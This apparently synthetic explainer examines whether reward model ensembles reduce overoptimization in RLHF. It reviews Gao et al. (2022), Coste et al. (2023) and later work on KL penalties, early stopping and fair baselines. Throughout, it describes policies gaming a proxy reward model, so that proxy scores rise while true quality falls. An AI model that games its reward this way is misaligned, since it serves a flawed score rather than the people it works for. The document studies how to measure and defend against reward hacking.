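# Do reward model ensembles reduce overoptimization? How the experiments measure it and what they show

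## What an ensemble defense claims and what a fair test must compare

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model toward behavior that people prefer but cannot easily write down as rules. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect comparisons in which people pick the better of two answers, and fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices. Finally, they optimize the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

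A reward model only approximates what people want. Under enough optimization, its score keeps rising while the real quality of the answers falls, a failure known as overoptimization. One proposed defense is an ensemble, in which several reward models score each answer and a rule discounts the answers on which they disagree. Ensembles remain the most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, according to *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for uncertainty-aware reward models. An ensemble's apparent benefit depends heavily on which score the experimenter reports and which alternative the ensemble is compared with.

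### How a reward model learns from pairs

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state into a single number. Each training example holds a prompt, the answer that a person chose and the answer that the person rejected. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the scores r to the choices:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

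Training minimizes the loss −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over the pairs. Suppose the reward model gives the chosen answer 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0. The predicted probability of the human choice is then σ(1) = 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would drop to 0.27 and the loss would rise to 1.31. Minimizing the loss therefore raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's.

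The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would fit the data exactly as well as 2 and 1. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that this arbitrary added constant, here 100, can even vary from prompt to prompt. That does little harm with one reward model, since optimization compares answers to the same prompt, but it causes problems with several, as the scoring rules below will show.

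### Best-of-n, PPO and overoptimization

The language model that writes the answers is called the policy, and there are two common ways to optimize it against a reward model. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest reward score. The policy's weights stay fixed, and a larger n means a more extensive search. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, updates the policy's weights. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a small update makes high-scoring answers more likely. This cycle repeats, often for thousands of steps.

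Measuring overoptimization requires tracking true quality throughout optimization, and collecting that many human ratings is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The gold model labels the training pairs for a smaller proxy reward model, the policy optimizes against the proxy, and the gold model then scores the results. In their experiments, the gold score typically rose at first and later fell.

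Searching harder can make results worse because it reaches the reward model's flaws more often, even though the flaws stay the same. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-n to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item. If one answer in a thousand is poor but has some feature that earns it a very high proxy score, such an answer turns up for about 1.6% of prompts with n = 16, 63% with n = 1,000, and practically all of them with n = 12,500.

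### KL divergence and the KL penalty

Researchers usually plot the gold score against Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the optimized policy π has moved from the starting policy π_init:

KL(π ‖ π_init) = average of log [π(y) / π_init(y)] over answers y that π writes

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If a policy starts out giving two possible answers equal probability and ends up giving one of them 90%, the divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. Real answers are too numerous to list, so in practice, as Lambert explains, one samples answers from the trained policy and averages the trained policy's log-probability minus the starting policy's.

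A KL penalty builds the same quantity into the reward. PPO then maximizes

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_init(y | x)]

where x is the prompt and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the new policy is four times as likely as the old one to write a certain answer, and β is 0.1, the penalty takes 0.1 × log 4 = 0.14 off that answer's reward. Averaged over the policy's answers, the deduction is β times the KL divergence.

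For best-of-n there is a standard formula that needs no sampling at all:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

At n = 16 this gives 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.83 nats. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) sampled up to 12,500 answers per prompt, or about 8.4 nats. Going from 16 answers to 12,500 requires almost 800 times as much sampling but increases the divergence less than fivefold.

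*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula, which the literature long treated as exact, is an upper bound. In the paper's simplest counterexample, a model has only two answers, equally likely, one better than the other. The selected policy can do no more than always return the better answer, which puts it log 2 = 0.69 nats from the starting policy, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The paper also shows that for the formula to be nearly right, n² times the probability of the most likely answer must be far below one, so that the same answer rarely comes up twice. At n = 12,500, every answer's probability must be far below 6 in a billion. Long free-form answers can meet this condition, but a one-word answer to a factual question will not.

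KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing different optimizers. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses much more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization, and they advise against comparing the two on it. In experiments by Coste and colleagues, best-of-n ends near 8.4 nats, while they cut their PPO plots off at 150. Comparing methods at a fixed KL divergence, or KL budget, therefore makes sense only when the methods use the same optimizer.

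### Three ways to combine the scores

Take an ensemble of k reward models with scores r₁ to r_k for one answer. Coste and colleagues test three rules for turning them into a single reward:

- Mean: (r₁ + … + r_k) / k
- Worst-case: min(r₁, …, r_k)
- Uncertainty-weighted: mean − λ × variance, where the variance is the average squared distance of the members' scores from their mean and λ sets the size of the discount

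Here are made-up scores from five members for two answers to the same prompt, with λ = 0.5.

| | Member scores | Mean | Worst-case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1.0, 0.8, 1.2, 0.9, 4.1 | 1.60 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Answer B | 1.3, 1.2, 1.4, 1.1, 1.0 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.19 |

Four members give answer A a score near 1 and the fifth gives it 4.1. The mean is 8.0 / 5 = 1.60, and the lowest score is 0.80. The squared distances from the mean add up to 7.90, so the variance is 1.58 and the uncertainty-weighted score is 1.60 − 0.5 × 1.58 = 0.81. The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules both choose B, which is the better answer if the fifth member is wrong about A. The mean chooses A. Averaging shrinks one member's mistake to a fifth of its size, which is sometimes not enough, so Coste and colleagues do not count the mean as a conservative rule.

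Each conservative rule has a drawback. The worst-case rule uses the lowest score in the ensemble, even when the member that gave it is wrong. The uncertainty-weighted rule requires choosing λ, and the right value depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance.

The arbitrary constant from the Bradley–Terry loss also matters here. Suppose the third member scores every answer to this prompt 2 points lower. Its scores become −0.8 for A and −0.6 for B, the lowest in both rows, so the worst-case rule uses only that member's scores. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that a minimum or a median is meaningless unless the members share a zero point, and they add a small term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, instead shift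 and rescale each member's scores using separate calibration data, though they warn that one global correction can leave prompt-specific offsets in place.

No rule for combining the scores helps when all five members score a bad answer too high, because the minimum is then also high and the variance is small. Afrin and Shihab prove that such a shared error cannot be detected from the members' scores alone.

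### What "reduces overoptimization" can mean

A hypothetical best-of-n experiment compares one reward model with an ensemble. Its gold score is set so that the starting policy averages zero.

| Answers sampled (n) | KL by the formula (nats) | Gold score, one reward model | Gold score, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
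| 12,500 | 8.4 | 0.50 | 0.93 |

Measured by the gold score at the end of the run, the ensemble improves performance by 86%, from 0.50 to 0.93. That percentage depends heavily on where the run ended. The gain would be 22% if the run had stopped at n = 1,000, and 1% if it had stopped at n = 100. The percentage also depends on the zero point of the gold score. If every gold score were shifted up by 1, so that the starting policy averaged 1 instead of 0, the final scores would be 1.50 and 1.93 and the gain would shrink to 29%, even though the answers would be the same.

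The gold score peaks at 0.90 with one reward model and at 0.95 with the ensemble, a gain of about 6%. A higher peak means that the ensemble can produce a better policy than the single reward model produced at any stopping point. A fuller comparison uses the gold–KL frontier, the best gold score that a method reaches at each KL divergence. In the table, the two frontiers nearly coincide up to 3.6 nats, and the ensemble's is higher only beyond that.

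Tracing a frontier for PPO takes more than one training run. Eisenstein and colleagues note that a policy halfway through a run may not be the best one available at its KL divergence, because longer training under a stronger penalty might reach a better policy at the same divergence. They therefore train many policies, each with a different penalty, for a fixed number of steps, roughly to convergence.

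An ensemble can also reduce the harm from a badly chosen stopping point. At n = 12,500, quality has fallen 0.40 from its peak with the single reward model and 0.02 with the ensemble. A developer who picked one of the four values of n at random would average 0.70 with one reward model and 0.85 with the ensemble. This may be the most useful benefit for a team that can't check quality along the way. However, it is different from producing a better policy, and a team that already knows to stop near n = 100 gains little from it.

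### Why stopping at the peak takes an oracle

Comparing peaks is stricter than comparing final scores, but it gives the single reward model a somewhat unfair advantage. The experimenter could find that model's peak of 0.90 only by computing gold scores at every n. A developer without a gold reward model sees only the proxy score, which keeps rising past the peak. Stopping exactly at the gold peak is therefore an oracle rule that relies on information the developer doesn't have.

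*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses a baseline of this kind. The paper first trains PPO policies without a KL penalty, plots the results against the gold reward model, and finds the point at which further optimization starts to lower the gold score. The baseline then trains up to that point.

Realistic substitutes for stopping at the gold peak need less access to true scores. Khalaf and colleagues call this peak the "hacking threshold" and locate it with a one-time calibration on a sample of answers that have both proxy and true scores. They suggest that the true scores could come from a language model acting as judge or a reward model too expensive for routine use. Human ratings would also work. *EvalStop* (2026) uses downstream evaluation scores to decide when to stop training, but has so far been tested only in simulation. *Goodhart's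 Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives a stopping rule that uses no true scores but requires a known bound on how far the true reward differs from the proxy. Because the rule guards against the worst reward function within that bound, it can stop too early and give up true reward.

The same standard applies to the ensemble, whose settings can also be chosen using gold scores. Coste and colleagues show best-of-n results for λ = 0.5, which they "found to be most performant", and in their main PPO comparison they give each method the KL penalty with the best final gold score. Choosing the penalty this way favors no particular method, since the single reward model gets the same treatment, but choosing λ helps only the ensemble method that uses it. The choice of λ probably mattered little in their case, because they report that most reasonable values worked well, and the worst-case rule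 has no such setting to tune. However, an experimenter who tries eight ensemble configurations and reports the best gold score among them is running a small best-of-n search, and the winner's curse will tend to inflate that score.

A comparison between an ensemble and a single reward model is fair when both methods have the same access to gold scores. If both can use them fully, the experimenter compares their peak gold scores. If neither can, the experimenter fixes every setting beforehand, or chooses it on a separate calibration set of the same size for both, and measures the result on new prompts. It would be unfair, for instance, to compare an ensemble tuned on gold scores with a single reward model that runs to the end of a fixed budget.

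### The baselines an ensemble has to beat

The obvious baseline for an ensemble under PPO is a single reward model with a tuned KL penalty. The penalty coefficient β should be swept and its value chosen by the same selection rule used for the ensemble. A comparison at β = 0 removes a protection that most RLHF training already includes, and a comparison at one small β chosen to favor the ensemble is only slightly better. Because a heavy penalty can also limit useful improvement, the results should include the gold score at each β, including values too large to work well.

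A fair test should also include early stopping, even though Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect in their setup. Early stopping takes little compute and is a standard defense against overoptimization; the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) includes early-stopping indicators among current defenses. For best-of-n, it means choosing a smaller n, which also saves money. In the invented table, one reward model at n = 100 comes within 0.05 of the ensemble's peak and needs a tenth as many answers. The largest values of n in such a table are a stress test that few would run in deployment. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 GPU-hours to generate and score 12,500 answers for each of 1,000 prompts, or about 42 minutes of GPU time per prompt.

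Five reward models take five times as much compute to train and run as one of the same size, and a compute-matched baseline gets the same total. How much this matters depends on the sizes of the reward models and the policy. Most of the ensembles that Coste and colleagues built have members of 44 million parameters, 220 million in all, while the policy has 1.4 billion, so generating the answers takes more compute than scoring them five times. Their largest members have 1.3 billion parameters each, or 6.5 billion for five, so scoring takes more compute than generating.

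The extra budget could go toward sampling more answers, but that may only worsen the results of a method that already overoptimizes. A single larger reward model is a stronger alternative, because Gao and colleagues found that larger proxy reward models reach higher gold scores. Coste and colleagues fairly reply that a larger reward model needs a larger pretrained model to start from, while an ensemble only requires fine-tuning an existing one several times. This matters when no larger pretrained model is available. When one is, a test of five 44-million-parameter reward models should include a single model of roughly 220 million parameters. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the gain came from the disagreement between members or just from more parameters.

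## The gold reward model experiment of 2022 and its KL penalty result

Many later tests of ensembles and other defenses reuse an experimental design that Gao and colleagues introduced at OpenAI in 2022. Their paper measures how quality rises and falls when a policy optimizes against a single reward model, not an ensemble. It reports that a KL penalty gave no better gold scores than early stopping would have.

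### How the experiment worked

Gao and colleagues took their prompts and human-written answers from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to train GPT-3 to follow instructions. They fine-tuned a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model on those answers to get the starting policy. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model.

The starting policy generated pairs of answers to prompts, and the gold model scored each answer. Gao and colleagues marked the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred, which gave them 100,000 synthetic comparisons. They used 90,000 to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters and kept the rest for validation. Then they optimized the policy against each proxy, with PPO or with best-of-n, and scored the results with the gold model.

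The labels are deterministic, so the answer with the higher gold score always wins. If two answers had gold scores of 1.00 and 0.99, a rater following the Bradley–Terry model would prefer the first only 50.25% of the time. Unlike human data, the comparisons therefore contain no mistakes by the gold model's standard. Gao and colleagues also tried drawing the labels at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, and saw noisier results.

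Because the labels are all-or-nothing, the proxies' scores correspond to the wrong degree of confidence. Gao and colleagues corrected this by multiplying each proxy's scores by a constant, chosen so that its predicted probabilities best matched the gold model's on the validation pairs. They also shifted every reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and rescaled the gold scores to a variance of one. The gap between proxy and gold scores is meaningful only if both are on a common scale. These corrections don't affect the best-of-n results, because shifting and rescaling a proxy's scores does not change which answer ranks first.

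The paper's appendix gives results for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy and n = 10, the selected answer was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100, it was an answer about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. A person would call that a mistake by the gold model, but it counts as an improvement in the experiment. Gao and colleagues say their main limitation is that the setup captures only the mismatch between the proxy and the gold labels, not any mismatch between those labels and what people want. They add that reward models may be substantially correlated with one another, in which case the synthetic results might not carry over to human raters.

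### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas describe the gold score R well. Both use d, the square root of the KL divergence:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β differ between optimizers and can change with the reward model. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimization reduces it. This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty, written below as β_KL.

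Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the curve peaks at d* = α/(2β), with a gold score of α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so d* = exp(α/β − 1). At that point the bracket in the formula equals β, so the peak gold score is βd*.

With invented coefficients of α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d* = 2. This is a KL divergence of 4 nats, or about 147 answers per prompt, and the peak's height is 0.64/0.8 = 0.80. For reinforcement learning, invented coefficients of α = 0.36 and β = 0.12 give α/β = 3, so the curve peaks at d* = e^(3 − 1) = e² = 7.39. The KL divergence there is about 55 nats, and the peak's height is 0.12 × 7.39 = 0.89.

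| KL (nats) | d | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.80 (peak) | 0.55 |
| 9 | 3.0 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 55 | 7.4 | out of reach | 0.89 (peak) |
| 150 | 12.2 | out of reach | 0.73 |

Best-of-n cannot get to 55 nats because that would take more than 10²⁴ answers per prompt.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats of KL divergence, before they ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The new scores followed the predicted curve. The reinforcement learning formula has a known flaw near the starting policy, where its slope becomes infinite.

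Later work supports the rise and fall in quality more than the exact formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied methods such as direct preference optimization, which train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It tested seven penalty strengths at each of three model sizes, with GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score. Quality again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The reinforcement learning formula fit the results, but the best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fit about equally well. The position of a peak may therefore depend on which formula the researcher fits.

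The early growth with the square root of KL also has a theoretical explanation. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) assume that gold scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They show that a policy with a KL divergence of K nats from the starting policy can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2, for every positive t. This bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). With σ = 1, for example, a policy at 4 nats can gain at most 2.83. They also repeated the gold-model experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The measured gains grew roughly with the square root of KL, up to a limit that depends on the number of comparisons.

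Independent random noise in the proxy would not make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, with the gold score and the noise both normally distributed around zero with equal variance, the expected gold score is half the proxy score. Raising the proxy score from 2 to 4 would then raise the expected gold score from 1 to 2. They attribute most of the actual fall to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may learn to reward longer answers and keep doing so after extra length has stopped helping. If every member of an ensemble learns this preference, they all share the error.

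Larger proxies overoptimize less. In the reinforcement learning fits, the same α could be used for every proxy size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Because the peak formula contains an exponential, a small drop in β has a large effect. In the example above, lowering β by 10% moves the peak from 55 to 106 nats and raises the peak gold score from 0.89 to 1.11. Policy size mattered much less. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

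A reader of the paper's online summary asked whether ten reward models with 10 million parameters each would beat one with 100 million. Gao and colleagues guessed, with little confidence, that the ten models would do "a lot worse" if trained in the ordinary way on different splits or orderings of the data.

### What the KL penalty changed

To test the KL penalty, Gao and colleagues ran PPO with several penalty strengths, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. The KL divergence leveled off during training under strong penalties but kept growing under weak ones. At any given KL divergence, the penalized runs had higher proxy scores than the unpenalized run, but their gold scores fell on the same curve.

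For example, an unpenalized run might pass 20 nats with a proxy score of 1.0 and a gold score of 0.7. A penalized run that settles at 20 nats might have a proxy score of 1.2, but its gold score would still be about 0.7. The penalty would have widened the proxy–gold gap from 0.3 to 0.5 without improving the answers. Stopping the unpenalized run at 20 nats would give the same gold score, so Gao and colleagues compare the penalty to early stopping. They set the penalty to zero in all their other PPO runs because it only widened the gap.

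The penalty kept the policy close to its starting point but did not raise the gold–KL frontier, which is the gold reward reached at each KL distance. An ensemble, or any other later defense, therefore has to raise that frontier.

Gao and colleagues trusted the KL penalty result less than their other findings. They mostly used default PPO settings and warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. When a reader asked for details, they replied that they had some evidence of other settings where the pattern did not appear, but had also seen it in other environments. Leo Gao also limited the claim to "our setting" in a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research.

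Even without a KL penalty, PPO discourages large changes from one update to the next, which slows the policy's movement away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues say they do not know why this indirect restraint seems to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty.

### Are penalized and early-stopped policies the same?

One reader of the summary noticed that penalized and early-stopped training have different proxy scores at the same KL divergence, so they must produce different policies with the same gold score. The reader added that the gold scores should stop matching as the proxy improves. If the proxy were nearly identical to the gold model, a policy with a higher proxy score at the same KL divergence would have a higher gold score too. Gao and colleagues had no firm explanation, but they guessed that penalized runs take many more steps to reach a given KL divergence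 and that the extra steps might exploit the proxy further. This effect could disappear with good enough reward models.

A second reader asked whether anyone had quantified the equivalence and how far apart the two kinds of policy were. Gao and colleagues answered that they had only observed overlapping gold curves and did not have the distance between the policies at hand.

In an idealized case, the two methods do give exactly the same policy. The best possible policy under a KL penalty has a known form, which Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, take as their starting point:

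π(y) ∝ π_init(y) × exp(r(y) / β_KL)

In words, the formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by an exponential of its reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Exact mirror descent is an idealized training method that penalizes each step's distance from the previous policy but not the total distance from the start. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) describes each step as an exponential reweighting of the previous policy by reward, and *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyzes the whole sequence of policies from the start. If each step multiplies an answer's probability by exp(η r(y)), where η is the step size, then t steps multiply it by exp(ηt r(y)). Stopping after t steps is therefore the same as training to the end with β_KL = 1/(ηt). With η = 0.1, stopping after 50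 steps corresponds to β_KL = 0.2.

This equivalence makes the 2022 result plausible but cannot fully explain it. If PPO had behaved ideally, the penalized and unpenalized runs would have had equal proxy scores at equal KL divergence, but their scores differed. The overlap of the gold curves is an empirical finding from one setup, so it has to be tested separately in others.

### Later evidence for and against

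The strongest evidence against treating the penalty as early stopping comes from Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained Qwen 2.5 models on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, supplied the preference labels and judged the trained policies against reference answers. They used early stopping for every method, based on the win rate during training.

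| Win rate against reference answers | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy | 3B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| Early stopping, no penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| Early stopping and tuned KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |

The penalty adds 4 to 9 percentage points, whereas the last two rows would be about equal if it did only what early stopping does. Part of the gain may come from selection, since Ackermann and colleagues tried five penalty strengths for the two smaller models and two for the largest. Selection alone is unlikely to produce a gain of nearly 9 points from two tries, though the 3B figures come from a single pipeline. The training algorithm may also matter, because Ackermann and colleagues used a variant of GRPO, a method that compares several answers to the same prompt, and made only one update per batch of answers. Their version lacks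 PPO's built-in restraint on each update, so an explicit penalty might have a larger effect.

Their second experiment is closer to the 2022 design. It uses Reddit summarization with an 8-billion-parameter gold model. It compares fixed KL penalties with reference resets, in which the trainer periodically replaces the penalty's reference policy with the current policy. For a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy, training with resets reached higher gold scores at a given KL divergence than any fixed penalty. According to the gold model's scores, the policy trained with resets beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time, compared with 62.2% for a policy trained with a fixed penalty. The advantage was similar in one of the three other models tested, smaller in another, and absent in the third.

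In theory, training to the optimum i times with a reset each time gives the same policy as one run with a penalty i times weaker. Yet Ackermann and colleagues found that neither a weaker penalty nor a gradually weakening one matched the resets. They attribute the difference to training dynamics that lead the policy toward regions where the reward model is more accurate. Whatever the cause, the result shows that the gold–KL frontier depends on the training procedure as well as the reward model.

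Some of their other results are weaker evidence for the penalty than they may appear. When a small language model judged answers to grade-school math problems, a 1.5B-parameter policy finished training with 1.9% accuracy without a penalty and 55.5% with one. Early stopping might have recovered much of that difference, because accuracy in a similar run with a smaller policy peaked early and then collapsed. When a fixed rule, rather than a judge, checked the answers, the penalty lowered the 0.5B policy's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%.

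In his textbook, Lambert also departs from the 2022 finding, writing that a higher KL penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance but may require more training steps. By contrast, *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* found that with KL penalties of several strengths, the gold score rose consistently only close to the starting policy. A method that keeps the policy near the kinds of answers the reward model was trained on avoided overoptimization at larger distances. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits how far a policy can follow a flawed proxy but does not repair the proxy.

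The 2022 result holds for one PPO configuration, and results from at least one later setup contradict it. An ensemble experiment therefore cannot substitute one baseline for the other.

### Why KL is a poor ruler across optimizers

Best-of-n and PPO accumulate KL divergence very differently. In best-of-n, doubling n adds at most log 2, or 0.69 nats. Gao and colleagues found that in PPO without a KL penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the length of a run roughly quadruples the KL. Each PPO update starts from the policy that the previous update produced, while best-of-n always samples from the starting policy.

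Some of PPO's movement away from the starting model may not affect quality. For example, a policy could change its usual greeting or punctuation, which would increase the KL divergence without changing either score. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the highest reward attainable at each KL divergence, using only samples from the starting model, and compared real methods with this limit on a safety task and a summarization task. Best-of-n came close to the limit, while PPO and GRPO stayed well below it. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) gives a theoretical reason for the best-of-n result by showing that, under its assumptions, best-of-n approaches the best policy available at its KL divergence.

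Conversely, a policy can change a lot while its KL divergence from the starting policy stays small. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study reward errors with heavy tails, meaning that extremely large errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore. For example, the starting policy might write a worthless answer with a proxy score of 1,000 once in a million tries. A policy that writes it once in a hundred tries gains about 10 points of average proxy score, with a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with heavy-tailed errors, some policies can reach any proxy score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence while being no more useful than the starting policy. When errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, a KL penalty is enough to get good outcomes.

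The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared light-tailed. For one of them, a search for high-scoring token sequences found only strings so improbable that using the best one 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.02. But light tails alone don't guarantee that a KL penalty will work. The guarantee also assumes that reward errors are independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues expect that real errors are not.

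A comparison at a fixed KL budget therefore shows only which method scores higher at that budget. In the invented table above, best-of-n leads by 0.80 to 0.55 at 4 nats, but reinforcement learning leads by 0.68 to 0.60 at 9 nats.

Comparing an ensemble with a single reward model is easier under best-of-n, because the standard KL formula depends only on n, so both methods have the same nominal KL divergence when they choose among the same number of answers. With PPO, researchers have to measure the divergence, which depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and the penalty as well as the reward. An ensemble could then reach a higher gold reward at the same KL divergence partly because its training run changed the policy less in ways that didn't improve the answers. Using the same PPO settings for both methods reduces this risk.

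### When to plot gold against proxy

The proxy score is a better horizontal axis than KL for comparing optimizers that use the same reward model, because they optimize that score directly and it therefore measures their progress more directly. When Gao and colleagues plotted their results against the proxy score, best-of-n and PPO looked much more alike. PPO at first needed a higher proxy score to match best-of-n's gold score, but its gold score later reached a higher peak.

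The same plot helps a developer who sees only proxy scores in daily work estimate how much real improvement a given score represents. It is less suitable for comparing an ensemble with a single reward model, because the two methods optimize different quantities. A worst-case score is never higher than the mean of the same members' scores, so an ensemble using it could appear to get more gold score per point of proxy score even if it selected exactly the same answers. Recalibrating each method's scores against the gold model's preferences, as Gao and colleagues did for their proxies, removes differences of scale, but the two methods' proxy scores still measure different things. Plotting gold score against KL under a single optimizer is safer for that comparison.

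## Coste and colleagues, 2023: five reward models against one

The 2022 experiment tested only single reward models. A year later Coste and colleagues, at the University of Cambridge and University College London, rebuilt it with openly available models and added ensembles of five. They describe their study as the first to test ensembles as a defense against overoptimization in language models. The ensembles raised the final gold score of best-of-n by up to 75%, and with a small KL penalty they prevented overoptimization in PPO. Some of the 75% gain reflects how far the gold score had fallen with single models by the end of the run, but the ensembles probably have an advantage beyond that.

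### How they built and tested the ensembles

The policy is a 1.4-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open language models. To make the proxies, Coste and colleagues took Pythia models of 14 million, 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters and replaced the layer that predicts words with one that outputs a score. This left proxies of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The gold model is a 7-billion-parameter reward model of human preferences from AlpacaFarm, which also supplied the instructions.

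Coste and colleagues first fine-tuned the policy and the proxy reward models on 10,000 demonstrations written by an OpenAI model. The policy then wrote two answers to each of 46,000 instructions, and the gold model's scores determined which was better. In a second version of the data, they mislabeled 25% of the pairs to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

The five members of an ensemble share the same pretrained base, demonstrations, preference pairs and training settings. They differ only in the random seed, which controls the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples. In the noisy version, all five therefore learn from the same wrong labels. Coste and colleagues considered it a mistake to give each member only part of the data, because a reward model trained on fewer pairs performs worse.

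For best-of-n, the policy generated a pool of 12,600 answers per prompt, according to the documentation of the project's code, *llm optimization*. Every method chose from this same pool, so none had the advantage of better samples. To calculate scores for smaller values of n, one sorts the pool by proxy score and weights each answer's gold score by how often that answer would rank first among n answers drawn at random. In a pool of three with n = 2, for example, the top answer ranks first in two of the three possible pairs and the middle answer in one, so their gold scores get weights of 2/3 and 1/3.

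This calculation averages over many answers when n is small compared with the pool. At n = 1,024, the top answer gets 8% of the weight. At n = 12,500, it gets 12,500/12,600, or 99%. The last point on each curve, where Coste and colleagues measured their main gains, therefore depends almost entirely on one answer for each of 1,000 prompts.

They trained the PPO policies for 3,000 steps, with answers of up to 256 tokens, and averaged their main results over three runs. Others have since built on this setup. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), for instance, uses the same gold model and builds its smaller proxies from a checkpoint that Coste and colleagues published.

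### What they found

With best-of-n and 44-million-parameter proxies, combining the scores by mean, worst case or uncertainty weighting beat the average single reward model. At n = 12,500, the gain was up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones (70% in the paper's abstract). With noisy labels, selecting by the mean score still led to overoptimization, but the other two methods did not.

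Overoptimization was harder to control with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two conservative rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of gold score. A single reward model trained on noisy labels needed a penalty of 0.2 to avoid a decline, with a considerable loss in final score.

Coste and colleagues also extended PPO to 10,000 steps, with noisy labels and a penalty of 0.01. The ensembles' gold scores stayed stable, and they conclude that ensembles remove the need for early stopping.

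The advantage persisted with smaller and larger proxies, with different amounts of preference data, and when 35% of the labels were wrong. Ensembles of four did about as well as ensembles of five in most cases, but ensembles of three did noticeably worse.

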